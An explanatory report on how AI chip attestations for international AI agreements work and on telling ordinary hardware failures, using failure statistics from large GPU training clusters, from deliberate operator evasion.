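# Telling hardware faults from deliberate evasion when AI chip attestations go missing

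## What a chip attestation is and what a missing one can mean

AI chips are the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that companies use to train and run large AI models. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips for months, and only a few firms make them, so people who study how countries might limit AI development often start with the hardware. One idea is that every chip should regularly send a report called an attestation. The report would state the chip's identity and the firmware or software it has loaded, and would be signed with a key held in the chip. An inspector, the body that judges whether everyone is complying, would receive these reports. The company or state that runs the chips, called the operator, would have to account for any missing reports.

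Some attestations would go missing every day, because hardware in large clusters fails often and a chip in a dead server cannot report. But an operator who wanted to use chips without the inspector's knowledge could also stop the reports and blame a fault. The two cases look the same to the inspector, who must find a way to tell them apart or, failing that, work out how much computing an operator could hide by passing off missing reports as faults.

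### Where such reporting exists today

As of early December 2026, no such system operates under any AI agreement. The United States and China have agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. In September, Washington proposed an AI incident alert system to Beijing. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal would not change chip export controls.

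The research is at an early stage too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of verification, from security features inside the chips to whistleblower programmes, and warns that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says most of the approaches it surveys need years of research first. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), by Chinese and Western researchers, still describes mechanisms of varying maturity that need more testing.

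The nearest thing in practice is a company rule. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said that "neoclouds" outside the US (newer companies that rent out AI computing) must use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to the IANS wire story *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 GPUs and works from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date, according to the trade site Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The rule serves export controls, which concern where chips end up. Verifying an agreement to limit AI development would also require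 knowing what the chips are doing. The Chip Security Act, which would write location checks into US law, was still a bill in mid-November, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

### One attestation, step by step

Attestation is an established technique. Banks, for example, can use it to refuse a connection from a compromised machine. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, published a general description of it in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023). The reporting device is called the "attester" and the party that checks its evidence is the "verifier"; here, those are the chip and the inspector. The manufacturer typically vouches for the device and supplies the list of acceptable values. This places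 a lot of trust in one company, and Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip verification.

The maker fuses a secret key, unique to each chip, into the silicon at the factory. This key certifies the attestation keys, which sign the data, and a chain of certificates links them back to the maker. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that without this chain, a valid signature shows only that some key signed the data.

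The inspector first sends the chip a nonce, a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted. The chip must include the nonce in what it signs, so the signature must be newer than the nonce. Without the nonce, an operator could save a good report in January and send it again in June.

Then there are the measurements. A measurement is a hash: a short fingerprint of a piece of code, which comes out different if anyone alters the code at all. As the chip starts up, each stage of software hashes the next one before handing over control, and the result goes into a protected register by a rule of this kind:

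new register value = hash(old register value, hash of the next stage)

The register's final value depends on every stage and on their order. Code that loads later cannot erase the trace of earlier code, because it can only add to the register and cannot reverse the hash.

The chip signs the measurements together with the nonce. On Nvidia's Hopper chips, the report reaches the inspector through the host server. A developer's post on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, traces the request through the driver, which is software on that server, to a processor on the GPU that provides the signed measurements. So even a healthy GPU needs a working server and network to report.

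Finally, the inspector checks the report. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a technical reference page, lists about thirty fields for this. The inspector checks whether the nonce matches, whether the signature verifies, and whether the certificate is valid, expired or revoked by the maker. The inspector also compares the measurements with the values in the maker's reference files, which Intel's documentation calls "golden measurements".

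A report that passes all these checks proves something fairly narrow. In the forum post's account, the measurements cover the driver and the GPU's startup firmware, but they do not show whether the chip is training a forbidden model or predicting the weather. Future hardware might report more. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses verifiable figures for the amount of computing, the hours of operation and the connections between chips, and adds that all of it would need strong protection against physical tampering. The chip's private key is the obvious weak point. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. A thief with the key could presumably also have another machine answer in the chip's place, leaving no gap for the inspector to notice.

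The nonce shows that the signature is fresh, but the measurements it covers can be older. Birkholz and colleagues describe a device that stores its startup values until it gets a network connection and a nonce. A report that arrives after a week of silence may therefore provide very little information about that week.

### From one report to a stream

A chip's state can change right after it signs an attestation, so a single attestation is of little use for monitoring. The remedy is an attestation stream, the series of attestations that a chip is expected to send at set intervals. Some of the supporting work is already in progress. The index *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* lists a 2025 draft on subscribing to streams of attestation events. On an hourly schedule, each chip would send 8,760 reports a year, and the inspector could notice when one is late.

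Four kinds of event then need an explanation, and they differ a good deal in how much they give the inspector to work with.

A *gap* is a stretch of time in which expected attestations do not arrive. It counts as one event, however many reports are missing. If a broken power supply shuts down a server with eight chips for a day, and each chip was due to report hourly, that one fault causes 192 missing reports. An inspector who treated them as 192 separate pieces of evidence would be badly misled.

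A *reset* is a restart of a chip or server that erases its temporary state and changes some counters. It often comes at the end of a gap. A quick reset can also fit between two hourly reports and cause no gap, so the inspector can detect it only from the machine's counters and logs.

A *failed check* is a report that arrives but does not pass. It is much more informative than a missing report because the inspector can see which test failed. Several of the tests in NVIDIA's list can fail for ordinary reasons, such as an expired certificate or a verifier that cannot fetch the reference file. A mismatch in the measurements is more worrying, but an operator who installed a new driver before it reached the approved list would also cause one.

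A *contradiction* is a pair of records that cannot both be true, even if each looks fine alone. For example, an operator might declare a chip scrapped in March, and the same chip might attest in May. A clerk may have mistyped a serial number, so the contradiction doesn't prove evasion, but it gives the inspector a specific question to ask the operator.

### Seven causes of the same silence

Gaps are the hardest of the four, because a gap has no contents to examine. Here are the main things that can cause one.

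| Cause | What happens | What tends to go silent |
|---|---|---|
| Chip fault | The GPU or its memory fails | One chip, sometimes its whole server |
| Server fault | The host computer crashes or breaks, so nothing passes the reports on | Every chip in the server |
| Network fault | A cable, switch or outside line fails, or the inspector's own receiving system goes down | Anything from one server to the whole site |
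| Power | The electricity supply fails | A rack, a hall or the site |
| Maintenance | Staff take machines down for repairs or updates | Whatever the staff planned |
| Retirement | The operator removes chips for good | One chip or a whole generation, permanently |
| Deliberate silence | The operator stops the reports and keeps the chips working | Whatever the operator chooses |

In a network fault, chips may keep computing at full speed without any bad intent. Even solid proof that a chip was running while its attestations were missing would therefore not show whether the silence was deliberate. Birkholz and colleagues list an unreachable verifier among the ways that attestation can fail, so the fault is not always at the operator's end.

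The pattern of missing attestations helps a little in telling faults from evasion. If one chip permanently stops sending them, that looks like a hardware failure, and if every chip in a hall stops in the same second, that looks like a power cut. But the operator controls the servers, the local network and the power, and can produce many of the same patterns on purpose. Unplugging a cable deliberately, for example, causes the same network fault as unplugging it by accident. Cryptography doesn't help here, because a signature can authenticate only a message that exists.

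In its usual setting, attestation doesn't require anyone to tell faults from evasion. Birkholz and colleagues' architecture treats a device as non-compliant by default until it shows otherwise. If a laptop fails to attest, the company network keeps it out, and nobody has to decide whether it was broken or hacked. A mistake inconveniences an employee. An inspector under an international agreement can't simply deny access, because the chips already belong to the operator and already work. The inspector has to decide why an attestation is missing, and wrongly accusing a state is more serious than wrongly locking out a laptop.

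### How much a suspicious sign proves

The inspector needs evidence beyond the gap itself. Suppose gaps with no matching entry in the operator's repair log are more common when someone has tampered. Even a strong sign like this usually doesn't settle the case, because of the base rate, which is how often an event, such as an innocent gap, ordinarily happens.

Take some invented numbers. One gap in 1,000 is deliberate. The repair entry is missing for 80% of deliberate gaps and for 4% of innocent ones, so the sign is 20 times likelier under tampering. Now consider 100,000 gaps:

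| | Deliberate | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gaps | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Gaps with the sign | 80 | 3,996 | 4,076 |

An inspector who investigates every gap with the sign opens 4,076 cases, and 80 of them, just under 2%, are tampering. Tampering is about 20 times more probable once the inspector sees the sign, but still very unlikely.

This table illustrates the standard terms. The *detection probability* is the chance that a test flags a real violation of a given size, which is 80% for a single deliberate gap. A *false alarm* is an innocent event that the test flags as suspicious. The table shows 3,996 false alarms, and the *false-alarm rate*, the share of innocent events that are flagged, is 4%. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which is 98%.

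The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under tampering than under failure: 80% divided by 4%, or 20. It allows a shortcut. The odds of tampering before the evidence, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, give the odds after it:

(1 / 999) × 20 = 20 / 999, which is a probability of 20 / 1,019, or about 2%

This result depends only on the ratio between the two rates, so a sign present in 40% of deliberate gaps and 2% of innocent ones would give the same answer, but it would catch half as many violations.

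A second sign, as strong as the first and independent of it, would multiply the odds by 20 again and raise the probability to about 29%. A third such sign would raise it to 89%. Multiplying the odds this way overstates the case if the signs are not independent. For example, a flood could destroy both the server and the office with the repair log, producing two signs for one innocent reason.

The starting figure of 1 in 1,000 deserves the most suspicion. No such agreement exists, so nobody could have measured it. If 1 gap in 10 were deliberate, the same sign would make tampering 69% likely. Two governments that agree on every fact about a gap could still disagree about how likely tampering is, because one of them trusted the operator less to begin with.

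Still, an inspector's main task is seldom to judge a single gap. Baker and colleagues are concerned with uses of thousands of chips over several months, which nobody could hide in a few hours of missing attestations from one server. Hiding them would take many gaps, or very long ones, and these would add to the site's total. This is why the definition of detection probability mentions the size of the violation: a test that is useless for judging one gap may still be quite good at detecting a thousand extra. But to detect an excess, the inspector has to know how many gaps a site would have had anyway, which depends on how often the hardware really breaks.

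## What breaks in Meta's largest training runs

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 language model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Of these, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, or about one unexpected interruption every three hours.

A single fault can stop thousands of chips because the training is synchronous. All the GPUs work through each step together, and none can start the next until the rest have finished. When one fails, the whole job has to restart from the last saved copy of the model. Most restarts were automatic, and Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Despite the interruptions, the job spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

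### Twice the chips, fewer failures per server

More recent figures come from Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, who describe a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. To compare the two, the Llama 3 count has to go into the same unit. Its servers held eight GPUs each, so 16,384 GPUs made 2,048 servers:

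419 interruptions / (2,048 servers × 54 days) = 3.8 per 1,000 servers a day

The true rate was somewhat higher if the job ran on fewer GPUs for part of that time.

Salpekar and colleagues do not give the number of GPUs per server for the 32,000-GPU job, but it was probably eight. Their test at about 100,000 GPUs used H100s, the Llama 3 servers held eight H100s each, and *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) mentions another Meta model, Llama 4 Behemoth, that trained on 32,000 H100s. With eight GPUs per server, the job would have had about nine interruptions a day, only slightly more than Llama 3 had on half as many chips. The 678 interruptions in the newer table would then cover about ten weeks.

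| Cause of unexpected interruption | Llama 3 | 32,000-GPU job |
|---|---|---|
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 (17.2%) | 155 (22.9%) |
| Devices on the PCIe connection | not listed | 122 (18.0%) |
| Communication timeouts | 7 (1.7%) | 61 (9.0%) |
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35.3%) | 50 (7.4%) |
| Software bug | 54 (12.9%) | 48 (7.1%) |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 (7.6%) | 42 (6.2%) |
| Kernel fault | not listed | 39 (5.8%) |
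| System reboot | not listed | 38 (5.6%) |
| Silent data corruption (newer job: also other numerical errors) | 6 (1.4%) | 37 (5.5%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8.4%) | 36 (5.3%) |
| Solid-state drive | 3 (0.7%) | 30 (4.4%) |
| GPU on-chip memory | 19 (4.5%) | 8 (1.2%) |
| Other or unknown | 43 (10.3%) | 12 (1.8%) |
| Total | 419 | 678 |

The Llama 3 paper gives 30.1% for faulty GPUs, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. With that correction, GPU problems of all kinds made up 64% of the total, rather than the paper's 58.7%.

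Both papers attribute 78% of interruptions to hardware, but both define hardware broadly. The Llama 3 paper includes suspected hardware problems and unplanned maintenance on single servers. In the newer paper's table, the rows that name a hardware fault add up to only 65%, so the 78% must also include some of the maintenance, reboots or kernel faults.

A cause's share of interruptions can also mislead. Memory became the leading cause even though its rate fell slightly, from 0.65 to 0.53 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, because interruptions from faulty GPUs fell about eightfold after Meta fixed particular faults and aggressively isolated misbehaving chips. PCIe trouble rose from a negligible share to 18%, partly because a firmware bug locked storage drives into read-only mode. One bad firmware version can therefore add a category of innocent failures that an inspector relying on last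 year's base rate would not expect.

Even with full access to its own machines, Meta could not explain every interruption. The communication timeouts come from a watchdog that stops the job when GPUs wait too long for one another, and the Llama 3 paper classes them as "Unknown". Together with the unknown row, they make up 10% of the newer interruptions. Finding the faulty machine is easier than finding the cause. Salpekar and colleagues injected about 1,500 failures into test jobs, and their diagnostic tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. An honest operator could therefore probably name the broken server quickly, but even Meta could not give an inspector a root cause for every failure.

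### One failure every 18 minutes, or every 50

The simplest projection to 100,000 GPUs keeps the rate constant at 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. A job that size would use 12,500 eight-GPU servers and have about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues give a much higher rate for a job of this size, with a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day.

| Basis | Per 1,000 servers a day | At 100,000 GPUs |
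|---|---|---|
| Rate of the 32,000-GPU job | 2.3 | 29 a day, one every 50 minutes |
| Rate of the Llama 3 run | 3.8 | 47 a day, one every 30 minutes |
| Meta's own figure for 100,000 GPUs | 6.4 | 80 a day, one every 18 minutes |

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* also estimates one failure every 30 minutes, assuming that an H100 fails once every 50,000 hours. The Llama 3 run had one interruption per 50,700 GPU-hours, so that assumption may well rest on the same evidence.

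The number of GPUs per server can't explain a failure every 18 minutes. At the 2.3 rate, Meta would have 80 failures a day only if it spread the 100,000 GPUs over about 35,000 servers, with fewer than three in each. It is also unclear whether the 18-minute figure was measured or estimated. The paper's introduction attributes it to "estimates from our studies", but a later passage attributes it to "our production data".

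If the higher rate was measured, there are several plausible reasons for it. New hardware tends to be less reliable. *SIGMA* (2025) reports 5.52 disruptions a day on a newly deployed cluster of just over 1,600 accelerators, about 12 times the per-chip rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job. The 100,000-GPU cluster also spans several buildings, and messages between buildings take 30 times as long as messages within a rack, so more of them may time out. Restarts take up to ten minutes at this scale, and a failed restart might count as another failure.

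These explanations have different consequences for attestations. Unreliable new hardware would stop more chips from attesting. Timeouts and failed restarts would stop the job while every chip kept attesting normally, so the figure of 29 a day would then be the better guide to gaps in attestation.

The 18-minute figure also strengthens the paper's case for its new training method. With a failure every 18 minutes and ten minutes to recover, synchronous training is productive only 44% of the time, and the new method raises this to 80%. With a failure every 50 minutes, synchronous training would already reach 80%. Nothing suggests that the 18-minute figure is wrong, but an inspector shouldn't use it as a base rate without knowing where it came from.

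### What each fault would do to the attestations

None of these studies measured attestations, so we can only infer how each fault would affect them. A fault can stop a training job without causing a gap in attestations if the chip can still reach the inspector through its server and the network.

Memory errors would often cause no gap in attestations. High-bandwidth memory holds the model while the GPU works on it. Error-correcting codes repair a single flipped bit, but if two flip in the same small block, the hardware can detect the error but not repair it. The driver then takes the damaged memory out of use, and the training process crashes. The GPU can usually run a new process straight away. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a cluster with 504 GPUs, lists restarting the software as the remedy for a contained memory error. The driver would keep running, and attestations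 would probably keep arriving. But if the memory is bad enough for staff to remove the server, attestations from all eight of its chips stop until it comes back.

If a GPU loses its PCIe connection, which links it to the rest of the server, the driver can't reach it. That chip would stop attesting immediately while its seven neighbours carried on. Lablup gives a server reboot as the remedy, so an inspector would see one chip go missing, then the other seven briefly stop attesting as all eight reset. Milder PCIe faults might leave no trace in the attestation stream. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) describes connections that fall back to their slowest speed without producing any error message, and an attestation is small enough to get through a slow connection.

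Kernel faults and reboots affect the whole server. When the kernel, the core of the operating system, locks up, the server can't pass on its chips' attestation reports. Salpekar and colleagues found that these faults were typically brief and that a reboot fixed them. If a reboot takes ten minutes and the chips attest once an hour at a fixed time, about one reboot in six will overlap with an attestation. The 77 kernel faults and reboots in Meta's table would then cause about 13 gaps in attestation. The other 64 would appear only as resets in the servers' own records.

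Switch and cable faults can stop reports from several servers at once. In the Llama 3 cluster, each rack held two servers, with 16 GPUs in total, that depended on the same switch. If that switch failed, all 16 GPUs would lose their connection to the training network, and the inspector would lose 16 reports if they travelled over that network. Lablup's cluster has physically separate networks for training, storage and management. If attestations travelled over the management network, a broken training switch would stop the job without interrupting the reports. A broken management switch would stop the reports while training continued, so the fault would not appear in a table of training interruptions.

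Many network faults are also very short. Optical links can drop out and come back ("flap"), sometimes within milliseconds, and a second attempt would get an attestation through. Borrill notes that engineers commonly set a time limit after which they treat a slow response as a failure. An inspector would have to set one too, and with a tight limit, ordinary delays would count as missing attestations.

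Planned maintenance would probably be the most regular cause of missing attestations. Meta (2024) describes "maintenance trains", in which staff take a small group of servers out of production, apply every available upgrade, return them and move on to the next group. Low-level upgrades can take hours or require a reboot. These gaps would come in groups and in a predictable order, so the operator could announce them beforehand. Meta counted thousands of disruptive tasks on its AI servers every day, whereas even the 600,000 GPUs it then planned to reach would have only about 170 interruptions a day at the 2026 rate. Not every disruptive task stops a server from attesting, but maintenance could easily cause more gaps than breakdowns do. A firmware upgrade could also make a chip fail its check when it returns.

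In silent data corruption, a chip computes wrong results without producing an error message. Meta (2025) puts the frequency at about one fault per thousand devices, which would mean about 100 chips in a cluster of 100,000. A faulty chip would keep attesting, and its attestations would normally pass, because they identify the software and do not test the arithmetic. The attestations would stop later, when staff traced the fault to a server and removed it. In the 32,000-GPU job, these investigations lasted from several hours to several days. The removal would be innocent, but it would look suspicious to an inspector, because a server with a clean record would stop attesting at a moment the operator chose.

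### Failures that leave the hardware usable

These cases differ mainly in what it takes to get the machine working again. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a *hardware-operable failure*, one or more training processes die or hang, but training can resume on the same servers and GPUs without a hardware reset, repair or replacement. A *fatal failure* requires one of those three before anyone can use the affected hardware again. A contained memory error is hardware-operable, while a GPU that has dropped off its PCIe connection is a fatal failure because the server has to reboot.

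Estimates of the share of failures that are hardware-operable vary widely. Kim and colleagues cite one study of 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. They cite another, on 256 GPUs, in which restarting the processes could resolve 73%. Applied to Meta's 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, these shares would leave between 0.6 and 1.8 fatal failures. This threefold range does not yet account for how long the hardware stays out of action.

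Whether a fault is fatal or hardware-operable doesn't quite determine whether it causes a gap in attestations. "Fatal" covers a GPU that needs a quick reset as well as one that is beyond repair. Lablup's list gives a GPU reset as the fix for faults in the links between GPUs and for a system processor on the chip that stops responding to the driver. A reset might finish between two hourly reports, whereas a replacement could take days. A temporary network outage is hardware-operable, because the machines work perfectly once the connection returns, but it could still delay or lose an attestation.

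Kim and colleagues expect failures that leave the hardware operable to become more common, because newer GPUs have more memory that can fail and are better at confining an error to one process. If that happens, interruption counts will become a less reliable guide to gaps in attestation.

### Why interruptions and gaps don't match

Interruption counts overstate attestation gaps when a job stops but the chips keep reporting. Software bugs and communication timeouts caused 109 of Meta's 678 interruptions, and most of those probably wouldn't stop any chips from attesting. Repeated trouble with the same server also inflates the count. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent corruption to seven servers. If staff removed each server once, those 37 interruptions would produce seven gaps. Lablup found a similar concentration in its own cluster, where three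 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times staff kept a server out of large jobs. Some of those servers were only slow, which doesn't prevent a server from attesting.

Meta's interruption counts understate attestation gaps because only machines in a training job can interrupt it. The Llama 3 cluster had about 24,000 GPUs, and the job used no more than 16,384. The other servers could break down without adding to the 419 interruptions, but under an agreement their chips would have to attest too. The same is true of spare servers and idle machines undergoing maintenance. If two servers fail together, or a second one fails while the job is still restarting, the table may show one interruption where an inspector would see two gaps.

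The counts also don't show how long each server was out of service. A large job can swap in a standby server and resume within minutes, while the broken server waits days for a part. Meta would record a short interruption, but the inspector would record the server's eight chips as missing until the repair was finished. The number of missing chips at any moment therefore depends on the length of repairs as much as on the number of failures.

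Changes in training methods could make the mismatch worse. Salpekar and colleagues propose splitting a job into copies that can continue without one another. In their test, 12 copies ran on 8,192 GPUs each. When the researchers deliberately stopped one copy, the others paused for about three minutes and then continued without it. An operator using this method might reasonably stop counting such events as job interruptions, even though just as many servers would be breaking.

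An inspector would do better to ask for downtime records, which Meta evidently has. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), a paper on Meta's use of AMD's MI350X GPUs, lists three separate measures for Meta's fleet: how often training fails, how much hardware is unexpectedly unavailable, and how often staff swap parts. The second is the closest to what an attestation stream would show. The inspector would still need updated figures regularly, because the training-failure rate on the AMD chips more than halved from its peak as engineers fixed new kinds of fault.

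## Why failure rates differ between operators and countries

Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day comes from one job, after the company's engineers had fixed several recurring faults. Records from other clusters suggest that failure rates differ elsewhere, so applying Meta's figure everywhere could mislead an inspector. Some of the difference comes from the hardware and its maintenance, and some only from what each operator counted as a failure.

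### Four records in one unit

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's two research clusters, RSC-1 and RSC-2. Its failure count covers jobs on more than 128 GPUs. A job counted as a failure if the scheduler recorded a dead server as the cause, or if the job failed within minutes of a critical health check going off.

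*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) counts serious GPU errors in the logs of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. It counts repeats of the same message from the same GPU within five seconds as one error.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest totals. Over three months, the 778,135 language-model training jobs on the company's platform had 38,236 explicit failures, which come with a clear error message, and 5,948 implicit ones, in which a job typically hangs or slows down without one. The paper gives no number of machines for these totals, so readers can't calculate a failure rate per machine. The totals would also be a poor guide to missing attestations. About half of the explicit failures were CUDA errors, a broad category of crashes in GPU programs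 that can come from a bug or from bad hardware. More than a third were overloaded processors, exhausted memory or full disks. Only 264 were GPU memory errors or GPUs that had become unavailable.

The same paper has separate counts for two jobs on a cluster of 9,600 Nvidia GPUs (1,200 servers), and these do give a rate. The fourth record, from Lablup, covers 63 servers with Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs.

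| Record | GPUs | Period | Failures per 1,000 servers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokolis and colleagues, RSC-1 | 16,000 A100 | 11 months | 6.5 |
| Kokolis and colleagues, RSC-2 | 8,000 A100 | 11 months | 2.3 |
| Cui and colleagues, A100 servers | 448 A100 | 895 days | 156 |
| Cui and colleagues, H100 servers | 608 H100 | 146 days | 82 |
| Wan and colleagues, first job | 9,600 Hopper | three months | 1.4 |
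| Wan and colleagues, second job | 9,600 Hopper | one month | 2.6 |
| Lablup | 504 B200 | 55 days | 2.9 to 6.6 |

The ByteDance rates leave out planned restarts and assume that each job used all 1,200 servers, for 90 days and 30 days.

### What the counting rule does to the rate

The rate for Delta's A100 servers is nearly 70 times Meta's 2.3, although most of those servers hold four GPUs rather than eight. This exaggerates how unreliable Delta is, because Cui and colleagues counted error messages, and many of the errors did little harm. They found 16,642 errors on the two kinds of GPU, but only 3,359 jobs that failed within seconds of an error.

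Downtime is a fairer comparison. Cui and colleagues estimate that Delta's A100 servers were unavailable about 0.6% of the time and its H100 servers about 0.7%, cautiously assuming that every serious error interrupted a server. Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025), in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, assume in a simulation that replacing failed hardware takes three to five days, which they say may be low. At Meta's rate of 2.3, if every repair took three days, 0.7% of servers would be out at any moment. An inspector who counts missing servers might therefore see little difference between Delta and Meta, even though their failure records seem very different.

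Even downtime can overstate how long GPUs go without attesting. One Delta server was unavailable for 23 hours after a GPU error, but that includes "draining", when staff let the server's other jobs finish before rebooting it. Its healthy GPUs could have kept attesting for most of that time.

Lablup's report shows the effect of counting most cleanly, because it has five different totals for a single training campaign on the same machines:

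| What Lablup counted | Number | Per 1,000 servers a day |
|---|---|---|
| GPU failures that an error code tied to a server and a time | 10 | 2.9 |
| Times the cluster went down | 14 | 4.0 |
| Failure events | 17 | 4.9 |
| Failures of individual servers, including slow ones | 21 | 6.1 |
| Training runs that ended abnormally | 23 | 6.6 |

The highest figure is 2.3 times the lowest, and no hardware changed in between.

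Better monitoring also raises a cluster's recorded failure rate. In spring 2024 Meta added a health check for storage that had become disconnected from its servers, and this fault quickly became one of the main recorded causes of failure on RSC-1. Kokolis and colleagues think the fault was probably present before but went undetected. Relying on a single error code lowers the recorded rate. On RSC-1, 57% of PCIe failures came without the code that normally means a GPU has lost its connection, so an operator who searched only for that code would have missed those failures.

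An attestation stream would remove much of this trouble. The inspector could apply the same test to every site, checking whether its reports arrived on time, so any remaining differences between sites would be real.

### Same chips, different wear

Meta's RSC-1 and RSC-2 clusters are the best evidence that real differences in failure rates can be large. Both use A100s and follow the same design, and Kokolis and colleagues counted failures in both by the same rule, yet RSC-1 failed 2.8 times as often. Its staff also replaced GPUs at about three times the rate, so record-keeping alone doesn't explain the gap. The researchers suspect that the difference comes from the workload. RSC-1 trained language models and other large systems, while RSC-2 mostly did computer vision.

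Chip generation also changes the kind of failure as much as the number. On Delta, an H100 had an uncorrectable memory error about once every 89,000 hours, and an A100 about once every 283,000. Most of that difference is because the H100 has 2.4 times as much memory. Per gigabyte, the H100's average time between errors was only about 25% shorter.

The GPU system processor, a small processor that takes over some of the driver's work, by contrast failed more often on the A100s than on the H100s. Cui and colleagues recorded 3,857 errors in it on the A100s and 3 on the H100s. The A100s ran for much longer, which explains part of the gap, but their error rate per server was still 300 times higher. These errors matter more for attestation than memory errors do, because the GPU stops working until someone resets it or reboots the server. The H100s could recover from or contain 92% of their memory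 errors and stay usable.

The H100 itself may not account for all of this. Delta's H100s come in a module that tightly couples the GPU to its main processor, and they had newer drivers. They may also have had lighter workloads. An earlier version of the study reported average utilization of 20% for the H100s and 51% for the A100s, and Delta's engineers had noticed that system-processor errors occurred alongside heavy machine-learning benchmarks.

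Newer systems could also make each gap in attestations bigger. Kokolis and colleagues expect Nvidia's GB200 systems to change the unit of repair from a server to a whole rack of up to 72 tightly connected GPUs. If staff took down the rack to fix one part, an inspector would be missing attestations from 72 chips instead of eight. Arfeen and colleagues also expect such systems to fail more often, because they contain more memory and cables.

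There is little evidence on how a cluster's age affects its failure rate. The SIGMA figures suggested that a new cluster can be unreliable while engineers find its early faults. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance's cluster had more failures late in its long training jobs, which they blame partly on prolonged use and partly on new code.

None of these studies isolates the effect of cooling. Cui and colleagues mention that repeated heating and cooling can loosen a GPU's connection to the server, and they suspect that the H100's taller memory stacks are harder to cool. The evidence on power is anecdotal. Delta had eight system-wide outages in about two and a half years, one of them after a tornado made the electricity supply fluctuate. The others came from networks, file systems and maintenance, and GPU errors caused none of the eight. A site with an unreliable grid could have many more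 outages that stop all its chips from reporting at once, even if the chips themselves are reliable.

### How long a broken server stays broken

The average number of servers out of service is the failure rate multiplied by the average repair time. At Meta's failure rate, about 7 in every 1,000 servers would be out of service if repairs took three days, and about 69 if a wait for parts extended repairs to a month, even though the hardware was no worse.

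Some delays have little to do with technical skill. In Lablup's cluster, recovering a training job by hand took a median of 3.3 hours but sometimes as long as 53, because failures also happen at night and at weekends. After one hardware replacement, nobody renewed the GPU licences, so the repaired servers could not rejoin the pool for hours. On Delta, a memory error once persisted for 17 days during the testing period because no monitoring was in place to trigger a reset. In the last two cases, the chips might have attested normally while doing no useful work.

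Careful operators can also cause extra gaps. When ByteDance's software can't identify the server that made a job hang, it removes the whole group of servers that were working together. In a 9,600-GPU job, that can be eight servers, only one or two of them faulty. The longer of the two ByteDance jobs had 15 such incidents and 128 in which the software traced the problem to particular machines. If each of the 15 removed eight servers, the total would be 120, nearly as many as the other 128 incidents would remove at one server each. Most of the 120 would be healthy, and whether they stopped attesting would depend on whether staff tested them in place or switched them off.

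Repair time also determines how many spare chips an honest operator needs. Cui and colleagues first projected that large jobs would need 5% to 20% more GPUs than they use. In their revised simulation of a month-long job on all 608 H100s, the figure was 5% when recovery took 2.2 hours and 2% when it took five minutes. An operator with slow repairs therefore has a legitimate reason to own more idle chips, which gives the inspector more chips to track.

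### A sevenfold swing in one year

All of these factors change over time, so the failure rate varies even within one cluster. Kokolis and colleagues found that the 30-day average for RSC-1 ranged from about 2.5 to about 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day within a year.

Chance cannot explain a swing of that size. If all 2,000 of RSC-1's servers had been running large jobs, the low rate would mean about 150 failures in 30 days and the high rate about 1,050. When failures are random and independent, a count typically differs from its average by about the square root of that average, which is about 12 for an average of 150.

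The failures had ordinary causes. A driver bug was the main one in late 2023, until engineers fixed it. The new storage check raised the count in the spring, and a handful of servers had a burst of network link faults in early summer. An outside inspector would have seen failures rise several-fold even though the operator had not changed what it was doing.

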